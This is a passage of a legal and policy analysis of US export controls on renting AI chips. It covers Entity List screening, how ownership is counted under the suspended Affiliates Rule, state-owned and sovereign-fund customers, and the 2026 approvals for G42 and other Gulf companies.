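The last row is odd, since BIS may have listed a company out of fear that it passes chips to China, yet section 744.24 still lets a provider rent that company a thousand chips if there is no sign that it is acting for a Chinese customer. In practice, the listing should prompt the provider to look for such a sign.

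Some arrangements that look like renting involve an item. If the listed company orders the servers and the provider only houses them, the company is a buyer and the seller needs a licence. The provider also needs a licence to send the company controlled software to install. A provider may not knowingly service illegally exported hardware, so it cannot rent out chips it knows were smuggled. The restriction on helping military-intelligence users applies to American providers whether or not the user is listed.

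The host country may be stricter than Washington. The day after the Megaspeed listing, Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise every data center operator in the country not to provide infrastructure, space or services to the seven companies BIS had just listed, as Tom's Hardware reported in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. That advice covers renting computing power, which the Entity List does not restrict.

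### Searching for a name

The Entity List gives names in Latin letters, and a Chinese name can be either translated or spelled out by sound. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which rented H200s in 2026, is 西北工业大学 in Chinese. A reseller's order form might call it Northwest Polytechnic University, NWPU or Xibei Gongye Daxue. A search for the exact official name finds these only if BIS has listed them as aliases. The restrictions apply to a listed alias just as they do to the main name.

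The provider should ask for the company's name in its original script, as written on the business licence, and its registration number. Chinese companies have an 18-character code that stays the same when the company changes or retranslates its name. The Entity List gives names, aliases and addresses, not these codes, but the provider can use the code to look up the company's former names, officers and shareholders in the official register and screen those too. The provider should also screen people under every known name. The Straits Times notes that a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, is also known as Huang Le, and a search for either name alone could miss records under the other.

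When a name is close but not identical to one on a screening list, BIS recommends comparing addresses, officers, business activities and contact details. It wants suppliers to ignore small differences in an address. "Queens Road East" and "Queens Street East" at the same number in the same building are a match, and so are "FaYuen" and "Fa-Yuan". A supplier that can't tell whether two addresses are distinct should treat them as the same or ask BIS.

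A company that shares an address with a listed party raises a red flag even if its own name is not on a list. The supplier has to establish that the company is not the listed party under another name and will not pass the goods on. BIS also lists some addresses in their own right, often those of firms that register or forward goods for many clients. A shipment needs a licence if any buyer, recipient or end user operates from one of these addresses.

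Loose searches produce many false matches. Suppose a provider opens 20,000 accounts a year, its software flags 2 percent of them, and five customers are actually on a list. Staff will review 400 alerts to find those five, which takes a hundred hours at fifteen minutes each. That is little work for a company renting out chips worth millions of dollars. Raising the required match score until only 50 alerts remain would save almost ninety hours, but a listed customer whose name has an unusual transliteration is likely to be among the 350 alerts removed. It is better to keep the search loose, check each alert against a second fact, such as a registration number or date of birth, and record which fact cleared each false match.

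Name matching cannot show whether a listed university's restrictions apply to its staff and students. BIS applies them to employees but not to students, though enrolment is a red flag. A provider should therefore treat a Beihang professor's personal account as Beihang's. If the account belongs to a doctoral student, the provider should ask whether the work is the student's own and who is paying.

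### The delay before a name appears

A clean search shows only that the government has not yet listed the customer. US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The public listing followed 17 months later. Until then, a landlord or cloud provider that screened the name correctly would have found no match.

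Investigators may hold back a listing to protect a case, but politics probably also played a part here. *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. It also cites a Reuters report from June that Washington was holding off on listing the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. The 13 months without additions roughly coincide with a trade truce between the United States and China. A Chinese customer's absence from the list in that period is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been two years earlier.

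Listings also take effect quickly once BIS decides. The Megaspeed rule bound exporters as soon as the government put it on public inspection, two days before its scheduled publication in the Federal Register. A provider that updates its screening data once a week could have been days behind. Providers should screen all their customers against every update and reserve a right in their contracts to stop supplying hardware, software or chips when a customer's name appears. They can also ask large customers whether any chip supplier has refused to sell to them. If a customer lies, the provider has a ground for ending the contract.

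### Footnote 4 and the Megaspeed listing

American export rules extend to some goods made entirely abroad. Under the foreign direct product rules, a chip from a Taiwanese factory can count as a US-controlled item if its maker relied on American technology, software or equipment. BIS attaches numbered footnotes to some Entity List entries, and several of these widen the range of foreign-made goods that need a licence when they go to the listed party. BIS has used Footnote 4 for Chinese companies whose access to advanced AI chips worried it.

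None of the seven companies in the Megaspeed listing received it. Chris McGuire, a former official, argued that the listing would therefore have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to get Nvidia's AI processors. Nvidia designs them in the United States, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. McGuire suggested that the omission was either an oversight or a deliberate choice to narrow the listing.

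Tom's Hardware counters that advanced AI chips already fall under a separate foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(h), which applies worldwide whoever the buyer is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS kept that worldwide scope in its November rule. A Blackwell chip from Taiwan is therefore subject to US controls with or without the footnote. Selling one to Megaspeed requires a licence because Megaspeed is on the Entity List, and BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial.

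This reply is convincing for the most powerful chips. The November rule already required a licence to send them to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but applications could still be approved, and the listing makes refusal the normal outcome. McGuire's point still holds for weaker foreign-made processors, networking chips and other data center equipment that section 734.9(h) does not cover, some of which Megaspeed may still be able to buy without a licence. This gap matters because a data center needs far more than its main chips, but it is much smaller than the one McGuire described.

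Footnote 4 changes almost nothing for a provider that only rents out computing power, because it enlarges the set of goods that need a licence, and renting delivers no goods. It is still a useful warning, since BIS is already worried about customers with this footnote for the same reason it worries about AI chips.

### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, the Entity List covered a listed company and its branches, but not subsidiaries that were separate legal entities unless BIS listed them too. For example, Tom's Hardware reported in *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* that the United States listed Inspur, China's largest server maker, in 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries until 2025, and that some of them had helped the parent get round the restrictions. BIS said that listed groups could create new companies faster than it could publish rules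 naming them.

Under the Affiliates Rule, a foreign company is subject to Entity List restrictions if listed parties own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, alone or together. The rule works the same way for parties on the Military End-User List and for SDNs under certain sanctions programmes, and it adds up stakes across these lists. It does not cover the Unverified List or the Denied Persons List. An affiliate can ask the committee that runs the Entity List for an exclusion, but it stays restricted while the committee decides.

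If an affiliate's owners face different restrictions, the strictest terms apply to it. Suppose one owner's entry requires a licence for every US-controlled item, with a presumption of refusal, and another's requires one only for items on BIS's control list, with a case-by-case review. Their joint affiliate gets the first owner's terms, even if that owner holds the smaller stake. An affiliate also inherits the footnotes in its owners' entries. In one of BIS's examples, an affiliate whose two owners have different footnotes needs a licence for foreign-made goods that meet either footnote's test.

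The rule applies only to foreign companies. A listed Chinese firm's wholly owned Delaware subsidiary is not covered, though anyone who sends items to the parent through that subsidiary still needs a licence. The November remote access rule does not have this gap, because it applies based on where the ultimate parent is headquartered, wherever the subsidiary is.

The Affiliates Rule is based on ownership, not control. A listed company that holds 40 percent of an affiliate's shares and can appoint its whole board does not bring that affiliate under the rule. BIS treats a significant minority stake or a shared director as a red flag that calls for more checks, and the committee can still list such a company by name. BIS chose the 50 percent threshold because OFAC already used it, so exporters would not have to learn a new test, and it asked for comments on whether the figure should be lower.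 Ownership is also easier to check than influence, because careful lawyers working from the same share register will usually calculate the same percentage.

Under **Red Flag 29**, a supplier that knows a listed party owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much must establish the percentage, obtain a licence or identify a licence exception before it ships. A licence application must explain what the supplier did to establish the percentage and why it failed. Section 744.24 depends on knowledge, but BIS can penalise a supplier that breaches the Entity List without knowing of the listed owner, and considers that ignorance only when setting the penalty.

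Ownership figures can be hard to get. Parker Poe (2026) warned that no commercial screening tool could add up ownership across different lists, and that European data protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law might forbid a company to hand over the data. The Chinese law looks like the more serious obstacle, because the European law protects individuals and should seldom prevent a German company from naming the corporations that own it. If a Chinese customer withholds the data, the supplier's red flag stays unresolved, whether the customer has a good legal reason or something to hide. BIS expected the rule to add only about 245 licence applications a year, which suggests that most of the cost of compliance comes from checking ownership.

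### What the rule means for a cloud provider

The Affiliates Rule extends a restriction on items, so it does not stop a provider from renting chips to an affiliate. It matters when the provider sends the affiliate hardware or controlled software, and even more when the provider is itself an affiliate. A Malaysian neocloud half-owned by a listed Chinese company could not get servers under US export controls without a licence, whoever its customers were. Lenders and landlords therefore have reason to ask who owns a neocloud.

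OFAC's 50 percent rule already applies, and it does bar providers from renting computing power to the customers it covers, but it counts only blocked owners. If an SDN and a company on the Entity List each own 25 percent of a customer, the Affiliates Rule could apply to that customer but OFAC's rule would not. A provider with a system for OFAC's test has most of what it needs to apply the Affiliates Rule. It would also have to check owners against the Commerce lists and add up their stakes across all the lists.

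ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports BIS's advice that exporters should screen names against the consolidated list and then screen ownership separately. This is also sound practice while the rule is suspended, because BIS still urges extra checks in its current FAQs when goods are going to a listed party's affiliate, to make sure that the affiliate is a separate company and will not pass the goods on.

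### When the suspension ends

The rule took effect on 29 September 2025. On 10 November 2025 BIS suspended it for a year as part of a truce in which China suspended its export controls on rare earth minerals. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months, and on 9 November BIS extended the suspension to match.

Sources differ on whether the suspension of the Affiliates Rule covers 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) has the suspension running through 10 January, which makes that its last day. The National Law Review uses the same wording in one place but elsewhere says the rule is set to go live that day. The earlier suspension is the best guide. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) wrote that it was "set to end November 9, 2026", and Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*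 (2025) took this to mean that the rule would return on 10 November. On the same reading, the rule would now return on 11 January 2027.

On the same reading, the suspension ends with Sunday 10 January 2027, and the rule applies from Monday 11 January unless BIS acts again. A supplier with a delivery due that Sunday should treat the rule as already in force, since it has nothing to gain by testing the date. The rule's temporary licence for some affiliates in friendly countries and some joint ventures had a 60-day term starting in September 2025, so nobody should count on it in January.

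Crowell & Moring also writes that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues during the suspension. That is doubtful, because the suspension covers the part of the regulations that contains Red Flag 29. The question makes little practical difference while legally separate affiliates are unrestricted, since the exact ownership percentage does not affect whether an affiliate is restricted. The older duty to check that goods will not reach the listed owner still applies.

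A further extension is quite possible. According to the National Law Review, the rule will probably remain a bargaining tool in talks with China, and BIS could suspend it again, revise it or bring it back at short notice.

### Adding up the stakes

In the simplest case, one listed company owns 30 percent of a customer and another owns 20 percent. Together they hold 50 percent, which meets the threshold of 50 percent or more. The rule applies even if the two owners do not know each other or act together. If the smaller stake were 19.9 percent, the total would be 49.9 percent and the rule would not cover the customer, though the supplier would still have a red flag to deal with.

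The Affiliates Rule does not multiply stakes along a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns 50 percent of a holding company, and the holding company owns 50 percent of the customer, the listed company's economic interest in the customer is 25 percent. The customer still falls under the rule, because the rule treats the 50 percent owned holding company as though it were listed itself. The same applies at each further step, so after four 50 percent steps the listed company's economic interest is 6.25 percent and the restriction still applies.

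If a listed company owns 25 percent of each of two holding companies, and each of these owns half of the customer, the listed company's economic interest in the customer is again 25 percent (12.5 percent through each). But its stake in each holding company is below 50 percent, so neither counts as a restricted owner, and the customer has no restricted owners. The rule doesn't combine the two 25 percent stakes because it only adds up stakes held in the same company. OFAC uses the same case to explain its own test.

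| Who owns the customer | Listed owners' economic interest | Subject to the Affiliates Rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Listed A 30 percent, listed B 20 percent | 50 percent | Yes |
| A owns 50 percent of a holding company that owns 50 percent | 25 percent | Yes |
| A owns 25 percent of each of two holding companies that own 50 percent each | 25 percent | No |
| A and B each own 25 percent of one holding company that owns 50 percent | 25 percent | Yes |
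| A owns 49 percent of a holding company that owns 100 percent | 49 percent | No, but a red flag |

To add up ownership correctly, the verifier starts at the top of the ownership chart and works down. At each company, it adds the stakes of all listed or restricted owners. If the total is at least 50 percent, it marks the company as restricted. Otherwise, it does not count that company's stakes in companies further down. Working up from the customer and multiplying percentages gives the wrong answer for the second and fourth of the five rows.

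The last row shows how a group could avoid the rule by cutting its stake in a company from 51 percent to 49. BIS knew this from OFAC's long experience with the same threshold. It accepted a fixed cutoff and relied on the red flag and its power to list companies by name to catch those that fall below it. That approach is reasonable only as long as BIS adds names, and for most of the past year it added none.

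### One customer under five tests

Ownership thresholds serve different purposes, and passing one is little indication of whether a company passes another. For example, an AI developer in Singapore might have three owners. Its founder, a Singaporean who lives there, owns 55 percent. A Chinese server maker on the Entity List owns 30 percent, and an investment firm in Shenzhen owns 15 percent. The server maker also owns 40 percent of the investment firm. No single person has a large share of the server maker.

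| Test | Whose stake counts | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 | Result for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed customer identification rule (2024) | Any individual | 25 percent, or substantial control | BIS appears never to have made it final | Names the founder and misses both Chinese owners |
| Affiliates Rule | Parties on the Entity List or Military End-User List, and some SDNs | 50 percent in total | Suspended through 10 January 2027 | Not covered, at 30 percent; red flag |
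| OFAC's 50 percent rule | Blocked parties | 50 percent in total | In force | Not covered; no blocked owner |
| Section 744.24, licence test | The customer or its ultimate parent | Headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country | In force | Not covered, if the founder really is in charge |
| Section 744.24, note on customer checks | Anyone located or with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country | Any ownership or control | In force | Reportable, at 45 percent |

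The Shenzhen firm's 15 percent does not count under the Affiliates Rule, because the listed server maker owns only 40 percent of that firm. It does count in full under the note on customer checks, because the firm is in China. Holland & Knight quotes the note as covering "direct or indirect ownership or control", with no minimum. The note applies according to the owner's location, so a shareholder who lives in Shanghai counts, but a Chinese citizen who has settled in Singapore apparently does not.

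Taken literally, the note would cover a French carmaker if a Shanghai pension fund held 0.3 percent of its shares. BIS is unlikely to want a report on every such fund, and the note requires only information and does not by itself make a licence necessary. Data centers have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule and can use their comments to ask BIS for a minimum shareholding. Until BIS sets one, a provider should record every Chinese stake it can find with reasonable effort and give its chip supplier the whole list, rather than only a statement that the customer is not Chinese.

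If the founder sells 20 percent of the company to the server maker, the listed stake becomes exactly 50 percent, so the Affiliates Rule will apply to the developer once the suspension ends. BIS could well regard the server maker as the developer's ultimate parent. The 2024 proposal would still have recorded only the founder, whose stake would be down to 35 percent.

If the founder sells 19 percent instead, the listed stake reaches only 49 percent and the Affiliates Rule does not apply. The server maker owns 40 percent of the investment firm. Together they would have 64 percent of the votes and could outvote the founder whenever they agreed.

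## State-owned enterprises and sovereign wealth funds

A provider learns little from adding up ownership stakes when a state openly owns the customer. A national grid company, for example, will readily disclose that a ministry holds all its shares. The provider still has to find out whether the company is renting chips for its own business or on the state's behalf, which a share register doesn't show.

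### How the European Commission judged independence

A merger case about British nuclear power stations includes an unusually detailed official attempt to answer the question. In 2016 the French utility EDF and China General Nuclear Power (CGN) planned to develop plants together at Hinkley Point, Sizewell and Bradwell. Central SASAC, the commission that holds the Chinese central government's companies, owned 90 percent of CGN, and the province of Guangdong owned the rest.

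The European Commission, which reviews large mergers for the EU, could take the case only if EDF and CGN each had sales of more than €250 million in the EU. CGN's own sales were below that threshold, so the Commission could take the case only if it also counted the sales of other Chinese state companies. It therefore had to decide whether CGN and SASAC formed one economic unit (Global Law Office, 2020).

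In *Case M.7850* (2016), the European Commission asked whether the state-owned company set its own strategy, business plan and budget, and whether the state could order its companies to coordinate their commercial conduct or make such coordination easier.

CGN argued that it was independent. Under a 2008 Chinese law, the government must not intervene in the legitimate business of state companies. SASAC had appointed seven of CGN's nine directors, but SASAC could remove them only for misconduct under the company's articles. CGN shared no directors with SASAC, and its confidentiality policy barred it from exchanging secrets with other state companies.

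The Commission was not persuaded. The same law lets SASAC appoint and dismiss senior managers, assess them every year and decide their rewards and punishments. State companies must also submit annual investment plans to SASAC and report any project they add later. As evidence of coordination, the Commission cited an alliance that CGN, its rival China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) and others had formed in 2014 at the government's direction, partly to stop them competing abroad. CGN and CNNC had also agreed on a joint venture to market a reactor they had developed together. The Commission held that the lack of shared directors did not prove independence.

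The Commission therefore added up the sales of every energy company under SASAC. ChemChina's sales alone were enough to pass the threshold, and the Commission then approved the deal. It left open whether companies under provincial governments belonged in the same group.

The reasoning about managers and investment plans applies well beyond energy, because SASAC has similar powers over the other companies it supervises. The Commission limited its finding to energy because it didn't need to go further to decide the case. It also drew the sector loosely, including ChemChina, a chemicals group, because it owned refineries. Fountoukakos and Puech-Baron, two competition lawyers, conclude in *The gradual evolution of the EU Commission's merger control decisional practice* that the decision left many questions open and so preserved the Commission's flexibility.

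A verifier can use the same two questions but should be careful about relying on the answer. If the Commission grouped CGN with too many companies, the result was a merger filing that EDF and CGN might have avoided, whereas a provider that makes the same mistake turns away a legitimate customer.

### Board, budget, mandate and users

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a state-owned company is acting for itself.

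| Evidence | What to request | Company probably acts for itself | Company may act for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Articles of association; directors' other posts | Directors serve fixed terms and hold no government post | Serving officials sit on the board; a ministry rates and rewards the managers |
| Budget | The approval for this rental; the source of payment | The company's own board approved it and the company pays | A ministry ordered the project or funds it |
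| Mandate | Founding law; the owner's yearly instructions or targets | The work fits the company's trade | The law gives the company security, defence or national research tasks |
| Users | Names and employers of everyone with access | Company staff only | Accounts for ministries, sister companies or the army |

Appointments are the easiest of these to check and the least informative. Any sole shareholder, public or private, appoints the board, so nearly every state-owned company will look dependent by this measure. An official who sits on the board while running a defence research programme is stronger evidence of dependence, as is a chief executive whom the ministry replaced for refusing a project.

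The budget is more informative because it concerns this particular rental. A company that wants chips for its own work will usually have a business case, a line in its technology budget and a manager who can explain both. If a ministry provides the explanation instead, the ministry is probably the real customer.

Suppose a state-owned railway in a country under no embargo asks for 128 H100s to forecast passenger numbers. The transport minister chairs its board, but the board itself approved the rental and the railway pays for it from ticket income. The only warning sign is the list of users, which includes twelve people at the interior ministry. The provider should treat the ministry as a second customer and carry out the checks for a government agency, starting with why the ministry needs a model of who travels where.

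All this evidence shows only the company's situation when it applies. A minister can phone the chief executive with instructions six months later and leave no written record. As with a government agency, the provider can limit the harm by naming the permitted users in the contract and checking log-ins against that list.

### The common-owner problem

A state often owns dozens of companies, and some may be on a restricted list. Suppose BIS has put a state-owned arms maker on the Entity List, and a state-owned airline from the same country asks for chips. If the state counts as one owner, the airline is an affiliate of the arms maker, and listing one state company restricts them all. If each company is treated separately, the listing does not restrict the airline or any other state company that the state might use to buy for the arms maker.

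BIS put CGN on the Entity List in August 2019, but it has not listed CGN's owner, SASAC. Under the Affiliates Rule, now suspended, a restriction on a listed company also covers the companies it owns, but not its owner or the owner's other companies. A restriction based only on CGN's listing would therefore not cover CNNC, which SASAC also owns, although European officials had treated the two companies as a single group. If CGN held half of their joint venture, the rule would cover the joint venture but not CNNC.

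OFAC's 50 percent rule also applies downward, from a blocked owner to the companies it owns, unless OFAC has blocked an entire government. President Trump's August 2019 order blocking the property of the Venezuelan government covered every company that the government owned or controlled.

| Approach | What connects two state companies | Result for a sibling of CGN |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2016 | The state can coordinate them | Counted with CGN, at least in energy |
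| Affiliates Rule (suspended) | A chain of stakes of 50 percent or more below a listed company | Not restricted |
| OFAC, when it blocks a whole government | Government ownership or control | Blocked |
| Section 744.24, the remote access rule | Headquarters in China | Counted, along with every other Chinese customer |

BIS has a practical reason for treating sibling companies separately. SASAC supervises roughly a hundred groups, including airlines, telecom operators and the national grid. If BIS counted them as one, a single listing would restrict US-controlled exports to much of the Chinese economy. BIS could impose that restriction openly by listing SASAC, but it has not done so, presumably by choice.

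A state can move a subsidiary out of reach of the restrictions on its parent without changing anything inside the subsidiary. Chinese state bodies may transfer shares in state companies among themselves without payment. A shipbuilder listed by BIS could transfer its design office to SASAC, and the office would become a sister company instead of a subsidiary, with the same engineers in the same building. BIS would then have to list the office by name to restrict it. A verifier should therefore ask a state-owned customer who owned it two or three years ago, as well as who owns it now.

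For renting, the problem matters less when the companies are Chinese, because section 744.24 counts their use together however they are related. It matters more for states outside Country Group D:5. In 2024, for example, the venture arm of the Saudi state oil company, Aramco, invested in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu, which BIS added to the Entity List in January 2025. That minority stake does not restrict Aramco or Humain, an AI company owned by a different arm of the Saudi state. Yet a provider renting thousands of chips to Humain has good reason to ask whether Zhipu will use any of them.

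A provider can use the Commission's question about coordination as a reasonable middle course. It can treat sibling companies as separate until it finds a link in the relevant activity, such as a joint AI project, a shared data center, staff who work for both, or a government body that allocates computing power among them. This approach will miss coordination that leaves no trace, which is another reason to name the permitted users in the contract.

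### Three roles of a sovereign fund

Sovereign wealth funds also raise the common-owner problem, because one fund may own a chip buyer, a data center and part of an AI laboratory. What verification can do depends on which of three roles the fund plays.

| Role of the fund | What the provider can verify | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Identity, authority to sign, published purpose, fit between purpose and use | Little, if the order is small |
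| Owner of the customer | The fund's votes, vetoes and board seats; sibling companies; named users | Informal requests for the finished model |
| Investor in the provider or in an AI developer | Its own investors' rights, and any capacity promised to them | Most stakes in other companies |

The simple case is a sovereign wealth fund renting computing power for its own use. It might rent two or three servers to model the risk in its portfolio. The Santiago Principles call on funds to publish their purpose, which the provider can compare with the order. A fund that invests oil income in foreign shares has no obvious use for 2,000 H100s, so a request on that scale suggests that it is renting for a company it owns.

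When a sovereign wealth fund owns the customer, the shareholders' agreement matters more than the fund's reputation. Its most important term is any right to receive the company's technology. The provider should ask whether any other body of the fund's state will get the trained model. It cannot detect a false answer, or a request the state makes after training, because the customer can copy the model off the provider's machines like any other file.

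A sovereign wealth fund that acts only as an investor is not a customer, so know-your-customer checks don't cover it. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund for AI investments, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but outsiders can't tell how much it holds. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, and the filing lists no Gulf stake because none reaches the 5 percent disclosure threshold, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Existing investors expect a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. At that valuation, a stake of just under 5 percent would be worth between $75 billion and $87 billion.

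When a sovereign wealth fund takes a small stake in a cloud provider, the risk lies in what may come with it, such as a board seat, access to technical information or a promise of reserved capacity. The stake alone does not give the fund any computing power. A provider can check its investment agreements for such terms. It should also run its ordinary checks on the investor's portfolio companies, preferably using staff who take no part in raising money. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review even a minority investment in an American company with critical technology if the investment brings a board seat or access to non-public technical information.

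State-linked companies can have more than one role in a single project. Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI is to use the site, and MGX, which G42 helped to found, has invested in OpenAI. Companies close to the Emirati state are therefore involved both as landlord and as investors in the tenant. A check on the tenant alone would correctly identify an American company but miss the Emirati role in providing the site.

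### G42, MGX and Humain

G42 is the hardest of the three Gulf companies to classify. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national-security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and brother of its president, controls it, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal story. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake also hold shares. A verifier who looked only for a ministry or a state fund on the register could record G42 as private. The US Energy Department's battery rule gives a more sensible result because it counts senior officials' stakes as the government's.

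| Company | Tie to the state | Access to advanced US chips in early December 2026 | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and its cloud division Core42 | The national-security adviser controls G42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | Five-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi, including Stargate UAE |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Licence needed; BIS intends to "favorably review" applications | Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI |
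| Humain | Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns it | Licence needed | 84-megawatt project with Nvidia; more than six gigawatts planned by 2034 |

The figures for the campus and for Humain, including a cost of more than $30 billion for the campus, come from The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026).

The first American conditions on G42 concerned its links to China. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024, G42 promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems and said that it had sold its Chinese investments. As part of the deal, the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments a binding assurance about security.

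In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements that BIS would oversee. It released few details of those requirements. Each allocation comes to 1.89 billion TPP, more than 150 times the threshold in the remote access rule, but is modest compared with Humain's plans. A rack of 72 GB300s draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so Humain's 84-megawatt project could power about 43,000 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. If Humain used that chip, the 2025 approval would not cover enough of them to fill even this one project.

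### The licence rule for the Emirates

The UAE received much better terms under a BIS rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). BIS moved the country out of two groups that it watches over missiles and over chemical and biological weapons, and into Country Group A:5 with the closest US export-control partners. The rule widens access to licence exceptions but leaves the underlying licence requirements in place, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), although press reports described the change as licence-free trade.

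Advanced AI chips still need a licence to enter the UAE unless the recipient and every end user is on a list of approved parties:

- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces
- G42 (with its cloud subsidiary) and Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

BIS expressly excluded state-owned corporations and the contractors of government agencies, so an approval given to the Emirati state does not extend to the companies it owns. This clearly answers the common-owner problem but has odd effects, because the UAE's army may import the chips without a licence while its state oil company may not. FinCEN's exemption for foreign agencies has the same flaw. BIS justified its choice by citing the two countries' military partnership and the UAE's help in the war against Iran.

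It is less clear who counts as an end user when G42 rents out its chips. BIS has long held that a renter receives no item, so G42 itself would be the end user. If renters counted, G42 could serve only government agencies and the other companies on the list, which would leave its cloud division with hardly any customers. BIS can't have meant that, but a supplier should get written confirmation before a large shipment.

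Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS to add them. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which normally review export licence applications, have no stated role in the decision.

The remote access rule of November 2026 kept the arrangement. According to Holland & Knight, it adds a licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities, alongside new requirements for the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk. The UAE requirement is new mostly in form. In July BIS had relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips, which it enforced in the UAE and a limited set of other destinations. The November rule abolished that requirement, so BIS needed a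 separate one for the UAE.

The exceptions set different conditions for American providers. In Malaysia, one of the five, a company whose ultimate parent is American needs no licence if it files its reports. In the UAE, the company must be on the July list, even if its parent is headquartered in the United States. CoreWeave, an American cloud provider, is not on that list, so it would need a licence or BIS's approval in Abu Dhabi.

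G42 and Core42 will automatically lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS explained in the preamble that they will have to apply to keep it if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, but it did not define the term. *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that export lawyers have never seen such a condition and don't know whether to take it seriously, and sets out several possible meanings of the term. The answers to the Commission's two questions from 2016 differ considerably depending on which meaning applies.

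| Possible meaning | Would G42 control its own strategy and budget? | Could the Emirati state still coordinate it with other companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation in an American state | No change | Yes |
| Sale of a majority to American investors | The new owners would share or take control | Much less easily, unless vetoes remained |
| A separate American-controlled board for sensitive units | Only in those units | Yes, in the rest of the group |

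G42 held exploratory talks on selling a majority stake to an American company, Bloomberg reported in September. Emirati officials had earlier indicated that American investors would own most of G42, the Journal reported. June Park, a political economist in Singapore, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi is more likely to hold on to the status than to restructure for it. Park's forecast seems more likely to be right, because BIS can extend the approval with a notice and the rule requires nothing more specific. G42 has said only that it already has substantial American ties and will comply with all requirements.

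### Objections to the Gulf approvals

**Ties to China.** Critics fear that G42's computing power could be rented to Beijing, Mattone (2026) reported in July in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called some of the commentary inaccurate, and Core42 maintains that the US decision to raise the UAE's export status will strengthen AI security, according to Combs (2026) in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*.

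The law has since moved closer to the critics' position. BIS had already made clear in July that a place on the approved list does not override its rules on end uses and end users. Section 744.24 is now one of those rules, so G42 would need a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies from its Emirati data centers. The rule does not cover Core42's sites in the United States, where the company is expanding a data center in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis.

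Enforcement is weak. At full size, Stargate UAE could hold about 7,000 racks of GB300s if it used that chip throughout. Renting four of those racks to Chinese companies, fewer than one in 1,700, would exceed the threshold. BIS says it keeps an export control officer in the country and works closely with the Emirati authorities. An officer can count racks but can't see who is logged in to them. Identifying the users depends on the operator's customer records, which chip suppliers now have to request.

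The July approval may have weakened BIS's ability to require reporting. BIS can attach reporting conditions to a licence, as it did in 2025, but members of the July list can receive chips without a licence, and the list sets no reporting duty for those chips. Conditions on the earlier licences presumably still cover chips that arrived under them.

Washington's response relies on what the UAE could lose. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under export rules. The UAE has just gained a place in group A:5, so it has reason to take the threat seriously. The threat is weaker against a partner whose military help Washington wants, and it works only if somebody detects the evasion.

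Four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to invest $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. MGX later used that company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the July export rule and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify (CNBC, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and an American official told the Journal that the UAE had proved a reliable ally by fighting alongside the United States.

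Both accounts could be true, and neither shows how well G42 checks its customers. BIS says it will judge new applicants partly on their compliance record, but it published no such assessment of G42, Core42 or MGX. Being on the list therefore settles only whether a shipment needs a licence, so a provider or lender should still ask G42 for its customer records.

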